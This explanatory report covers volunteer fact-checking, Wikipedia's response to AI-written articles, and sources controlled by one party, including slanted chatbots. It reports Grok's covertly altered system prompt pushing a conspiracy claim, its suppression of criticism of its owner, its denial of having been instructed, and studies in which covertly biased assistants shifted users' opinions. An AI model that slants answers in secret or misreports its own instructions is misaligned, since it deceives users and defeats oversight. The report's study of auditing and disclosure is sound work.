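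AI writers accounted for about 18 percent of displayed notes in early January 2026, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By June, a single system, the Community Writer, wrote 52 percent of them. It belongs to X's owner and uses versions of the owner's AI model, Grok. The system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes but received only 22 percent of contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes its own notes when the first few ratings are poor. Miller and colleagues report that X displayed 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier, and partly credit AI writers for the increase.

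*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an independent field test, compared notes by the researchers' own AI writer with notes by humans. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes, but contributors rated only 1 percent of the AI notes as unhelpful, compared with 4 percent of the human notes. The AI was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later and so received fewer ratings. It still had a larger share of its notes displayed than 85 percent of individual human writers.

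These studies measure whether raters liked the notes, and raters can miss an error in a well-written note with a plausible source. Relying heavily on one system also risks shared error, because if Grok gets a subject wrong, it could repeat the mistake in thousands of notes. Of the posts that displayed a helpful note, 42 percent had no human proposal to compare it with. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that contributors were satisfied with the AI's note, but some may have stopped writing notes.

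AI can draft notes in almost any quantity, so the supply of ratings now limits Community Notes more than the supply of notes does. In June, more than half of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be displayed.

### Meta's version

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar program on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025. In September 2026 it began testing the program in 16 Latin American countries, where it isn't publishing notes yet. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, the company notifies some people who shared or commented on a post before it received a note. These notifications could partly make up for late corrections, since a note otherwise reaches only people who see the post afterwards.

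Meta reported that Community Notes had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes after a year and a half, or about one note for every 28 contributors (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026, but these figures don't show whether notes changed what people believed or shared.

*Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, by the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content decisions, recommends initially leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks. Coordinated accounts could manipulate which notes appear, and Meta has not yet shown that its safeguards would prevent this. The Board expects AI to increase the risk. It also warns against relying on a model that places everyone on a single scale of disagreement. In a country divided by both language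 and religion, a note could win support from speakers of both languages who all belong to the religious majority.

### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

Many people on X reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a Community Note, and they usually receive an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Only 3.3 percent of the posts displayed a note when the researchers collected the data several months later, or about one post for every 30 answers from Grok.

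Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51 percent as true. Community Notes can't help people who wrongly doubt an accurate post, because X displays only notes that label a post misleading. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in this sample, but X's rules barred it from displaying any of them. A campaign that makes people doubt accurate reports would therefore be especially hard for Community Notes to correct.

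The best measure of Grok's accuracy covers only 188 posts. Wack and Warren cite research by Renault and colleagues in which Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 percent). But the fact-checkers disagreed so often that their verdicts are a poor standard of truth.

An earlier version of that research, *@Grok Is This True?*, compared Grok with the AI search service Perplexity. Of the posts that both rated, 13.6 percent were rated true by one and false by the other. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when people knew that a check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines.

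A chatbot's answer also reaches few other readers because it appears under the user's question, while a note appears on the post itself. Only 30 percent of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link, so readers often had no easy way to check them.

Chatbots may also draw volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator describes research by Zhou and Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok became available on X in March 2025 to project how many people would have taken part without it. Over the next three months, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Other changes at X could have contributed, but people have less reason to write a note when they can get an answer immediately.

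### Wikipedia corrects after publishing

Community Notes hides a correction until people agree on it, while Wikipedia usually publishes an edit immediately and relies on other editors to fix any mistakes. Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can undo an hour of vandalism with a few clicks. Editors can also ask for alerts when someone changes an article they care about.

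Wikipedia editors usually repair obvious damage quickly. Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave found in 2004 that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes. The average repair time was more than a week, because a few deletions went unnoticed for a very long time.

Software now catches much of the vandalism on Wikipedia before a person sees it. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker studied four periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, one of the main anti-vandalism programs, stopped working. Bad edits typically stayed up almost twice as long, but human editors eventually undid the damage that the program would have caught.

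Subtle errors last longer because they look like ordinary edits. A program can detect an obscenity or a missing page, but someone has to know or look up a politician's birth year to notice that it is wrong. In 2005, an invented claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been a suspect in the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months.

Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec reported a similar pattern in 2016 for Wikipedia articles that were entirely hoaxes. Editors caught about nine in ten within a day, but about one in a hundred survived for more than a year. People shown a hoax beside a genuine article identified the hoax only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

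### AI-written articles on Wikipedia

AI makes it easy to produce articles that, like the hoaxes that survived, are fluent, neatly formatted and full of references, some of which don't exist. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated that at least 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles in August 2024 contained substantial AI-generated text. Their detection software could be wrong about individual articles, but it flagged far fewer articles written before ChatGPT's release.

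Editors responded by making AI-written articles quicker to remove. Deleting an article usually requires about a week of discussion. In August 2025 the English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to immediately delete articles that showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as references to nonexistent books or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026 it prohibited using AI to write or rewrite articles, except for translation and light copyediting.

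The quick-deletion rule saves time because an administrator needs to find only one clear sign, not check every sentence. Suppose someone generates 60 articles in an hour, and an editor needs 30 minutes to check each one properly, or 30 hours in total. If an obvious sign lets editors reject 50 of the articles in two minutes each, the total falls to less than 7 hours. A careful campaigner would remove those signs and use real references, leaving editors with the full 30 hours of work.

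Wikipedia's rules partly protect against one-sided articles that contain no false statements. Articles must fairly represent the significant views in reliable sources, so an editor can add what a campaign left out. Community Notes can also add missing context, but only if people on both sides agree that readers need it.

### What volunteers cannot see

Volunteers in both systems can correct only what they can read. Meta doesn't allow notes on private posts, messages or advertisements. Nobody can attach a note to a private conversation with a chatbot, and a Wikipedia editor can't know that it took place.

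Volunteers can correct a claim made in a private chat once someone repeats it in public, but their corrections would reach only a small part of a campaign conducted through such chats. Suppose a chatbot misleads a million people and 2 percent of them post the claim on X. If those 20,000 posts received notes at the same rate as the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 660 would display one. The 980,000 people who didn't post would give volunteers nothing to correct, although some might see a note on another person's post or read an accurate Wikipedia article.

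Public AI campaigns are easier to find but could overwhelm the people who check them. If contributors can rate notes on 1,000 misleading posts a day and a campaign increases the number of such posts from 2,000 to 20,000 a day, the share they can cover falls from 50 percent to 5 percent. AI-written notes wouldn't solve this, because people still have to rate them.

AI could take over some of the rating of Community Notes and check whether Wikipedia's references exist and support the text. This would let correction grow with the volume of misleading material. But if AI both wrote and approved the notes, people would no longer provide an independent check, and a mistake shared by several models could pass both stages.

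## When one party controls the source of information

Rival campaigners, traders and volunteers can correct a false belief only if people hear from them. People who depend on a single source may not hear from them, and the source's owner can slant the information they get. Studies of television and censored news suggest that free access to another source doesn't solve this, because few people use it. Chatbot users have noticed obvious slanting within hours, but experiments suggest that they often miss subtler forms.

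### How a controlled source differs from a campaign

The owner of a source that people consult every day already has their attention, which a campaigner has to win. These people may also never hear the other side's case.

The counter-message may not reach people because nobody can deliver it, as when a government blocks foreign news. People may also not look for it, even when it is freely available. In that case, lifting a ban or launching a competitor changes little.

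### One-sided television and votes

Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections show how much a missing counter-message can matter. Only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Which areas had a signal was largely accidental, once researchers accounted for known differences between them. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, estimate that NTV lowered the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

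These effects are far larger than those of American campaign advertising, probably because voters without NTV had no similar channel to watch. In an earlier version of the study, Enikolopov and colleagues found smaller effects on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news. NTV was independent of the government but not necessarily neutral, so we can't tell from the results which voters were better informed. But they suggest that people without the channel didn't make up for it by reading or talking to others.

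A source can also move votes when its bias is obvious. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Russian television signals crossed into Ukraine, but because of the terrain, some settlements received them clearly while their neighbors received nothing. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, found that the broadcasts increased support for pro-Russian candidates among people who already leaned that way. Opponents kept their views or moved further away from Russia. The total pro-Russian vote rose because the region had historically supported such candidates.

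The same broadcasts could have had much less effect in a population with fewer sympathizers. Suppose they move sympathizers 5 points toward Russia and opponents 2 points away. Where 60 percent of people are sympathizers, average opinion moves 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 points toward Russia. Where only 40 percent are, it moves 0.8 points. These results suggest that people discount a persuader they recognize mainly when they already disagree with it.

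### Free access to uncensored news

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people would look beyond one-sided news if they could. They randomly divided about 1,800 university students in Beijing into groups and gave some groups 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet censorship. Nearly half of the students given access never used the tools, and almost none of those who did use them spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

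For four months, the researchers also encouraged some students with newsletters about foreign websites, then news quizzes with small cash rewards. According to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, these students went from spending almost no time reading *The New York Times* in Chinese to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, and about 23 percent of the newly exposed students were paying for their own access by the end.

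Through the reading, students learned about events that the domestic media had censored and became more skeptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the median student moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. Students with few other sources of uncensored information changed most.

Fear of punishment probably wasn't the main reason the other students ignored foreign news, since small rewards were enough to change the habit. Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of the news, which is hard for people to judge when they have never read the source.

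The information did not spread far on its own. When a student who actively read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In the researchers' simulations, this sharing was too limited to inform the whole student population, even if many more students received free access, but giving every student the encouragement as well would have been enough.

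### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Americans can change the channel without bypassing a censor, but regular viewers of one partisan network often don't. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) randomly chose about 40 percent of 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. These viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks in September 2020 and took quizzes to show that they had paid attention.

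Nearly all of the participants were conservative and already disliked CNN, yet some of their opinions changed. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they became 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that they saw ratings of Donald Trump fall by 3 points but saw no effect on how people voted.

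Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to facts that Fox had left out. They call this selective reporting "partisan coverage filtering" and found it on both Fox and CNN. Fox gave little attention to Trump's failures in the pandemic, while CNN gave little to his success in normalizing relations between Israel and several Arab states. Viewers can't easily allow for omissions because they don't know what the network left out.

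Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the correction had largely faded two months later, when most participants had returned to Fox, although Kalla has described the later data as inconclusive. This return to earlier opinions resembles self-correction, but it happened because their old source was influencing them again.

The Beijing students may have kept reading because they came to trust foreign news more. Fox viewers became more critical of Fox but thought no better of CNN, so they had little reason to keep watching CNN once the payments ended. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but they suggest that people need both to learn that their usual source is biased and to find an alternative worth using.

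People can also end up with a slanted source for reasons unrelated to politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that viewers who don't fully share a channel's slant can choose it for its other qualities and then keep watching out of habit. Someone might similarly choose a chatbot because it writes good code, and later ask it about a referendum.

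### How users noticed Grok's tilt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into X, began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics and received one of these replies, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Other users received them after asking about video games or the renaming of the streaming service Max.

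Users noticed because Grok's replies had nothing to do with their questions, and they posted screenshots. The next day xAI, which develops Grok, said someone had made an unauthorized change to the chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company adds to every conversation. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, the change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI reversed the change and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed its review process.

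If the instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, users might have taken much longer to notice. Many of Grok's replies are also public on X, so strangers could compare them, which they couldn't have done with private chats. But users can sometimes catch less obvious changes. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's Grok AI is spamming X users about South African race* notes that earlier in 2025, users had caught Grok suppressing results critical of Trump and of xAI's owner, Elon Musk.

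Asking Grok about its instructions was not a reliable way to check them. In one reply quoted by VentureBeat, it mentioned an instruction about the subject, but according to eWeek, when CNBC asked, it denied that anyone had programmed it to promote such claims.

### Assistants that answer questions with a slant

A biased assistant can change opinions without openly arguing for anything. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The researchers had secretly instructed some versions of the chatbot to be liberal or conservative. Most participants used it like a search engine, and about 81 percent began by asking what the topic was.

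Opinions often moved toward the chatbot's side, even when it was the other party's. The liberal version did not increase support for liberal topics more than the neutral version did, because the neutral version had already moved people in that direction. A chatbot can therefore shift opinion without being told to take a side.

Participants also acted as mayors dividing money among four city services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share when the chatbot leaned toward the other party.

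| Service | Democrats with a conservative chatbot (percentage points) | Republicans with a liberal chatbot (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. As with the television networks, the slant came mostly from which topics the chatbot discussed.

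Of the people who used a biased version, 54 percent said it was probably or definitely biased. Their views shifted about as much as the views of those who hadn't noticed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments in which warnings about persuasion halved its effect, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit from noticing it.

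### Writing aids that suggest opinions

A writing assistant can put a slanted opinion into the user's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI that favored one side and suggested how to continue their sentences. They were about twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without help.

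In a later survey, 45 percent of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Most of the assistant's users hadn't simply accepted its text, since they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves.

Few users noticed the slant, especially among those who agreed with it. Only 10 percent of people whose views matched the assistant's said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed. Separate raters judged that 86 percent of its complete suggested sentences supported the intended side.

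A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests that the act of writing contributes to the effect. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that biased suggestions moved opinions about standardized testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or up to about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Reading the same arguments as a list moved opinions less. Even the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the AI's position. This was the study in which warnings did not help.

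*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone who honestly judges every suggestion can still write a one-sided essay if the assistant never suggests the best argument for the other side. However, the study wasn't designed to test cause and effect.

Writing aids can also spread a slant to people who don't use them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version 63 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. If thousands of people posted such paragraphs, averaging their opinions would not remove a slant they all picked up from the AI.

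### Rival assistants and users who leave

Even a slight slant can matter if enough people depend on the source. Suppose 40 percent of voters ask the same assistant about a referendum, and its slant switches one in a hundred of them from "yes" to "no", which is roughly the estimate from the eight-week covert experiment. That would switch four in every thousand voters, enough to have reversed Moldova's result.

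Competing AI assistants are a good defense against obvious bias, because a person who receives a strange answer can put the same question to another chatbot in seconds, and journalists can compare answers from several. But someone who receives a plausible answer has no particular reason to check it, just as the Beijing students had none to open a foreign newspaper. Schools or election offices could encourage people to compare answers before a vote. Nobody has tested whether this would create a lasting habit, as the newsletters and quizzes did in Beijing.

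Competition between assistants can also protect a population whose members never compare answers, because opposite slants offset each other on average. This fails if most people use one assistant, or if rival assistants share a slant because they learned from similar material.

The threat of losing users discourages a company from biasing its chatbot in obvious ways, but few users will leave over a bias that few notice. Those who do notice are likely to be the ones who disagree with it. If they leave, the chatbot reaches fewer people, but its remaining users are mostly sympathizers, who are easier to persuade. Sympathizers were the group that Russian television influenced most in Ukraine.

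### Disclosure and outside audits

The European rule requires that people know when they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't tell them which way the AI leans. Showing people the chatbot's instructions worked better in the UK experiment, but those instructions openly described a persuasion campaign.

After the May episode, xAI published Grok's system prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Publishing the prompts makes a crude political instruction easy to find, provided the published version is the one in use. A slight bias is harder to find this way because it can come from a model's training or its choice of sources without appearing in any instruction. Readers may also fail to foresee what an instruction will do. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI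 removed a directive from Grok's instructions only after Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025.

Outside audits are the most promising defense against a slight, steady tilt because they can detect patterns that no single user would see. Suppose an assistant's owner raises the share of its answers favoring "yes" in a referendum from a balanced 50 percent to 55 percent. A user who asks ten questions can't tell the difference. An auditor who collects about 780 independent answers has an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the owner raises the share only to 51 percent, the auditor needs about 19,600 answers for the same chance, which would cost less than $200 at a cent each.

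Deciding what a balanced answer would be is harder. The neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment moved people's opinions, so an auditor who used it as the standard would have missed its influence. Equal praise for both sides isn't a good standard either when the evidence favors one of them. Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by asking the same questions every week and looking for sudden changes, but they would miss a slant that had been there from the start.

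Auditors also need to see the answers that ordinary users see. The change to Grok in May was made to the instructions for its replies on X, so an audit through a separate service for developers could have missed it. An assistant that stores past conversations may also answer a new test account differently from a user who has discussed politics with it for a year. Auditors could ask volunteers to share their past conversations. The owner wouldn't know in advance which users would volunteer, so it couldn't give balanced answers only to them.
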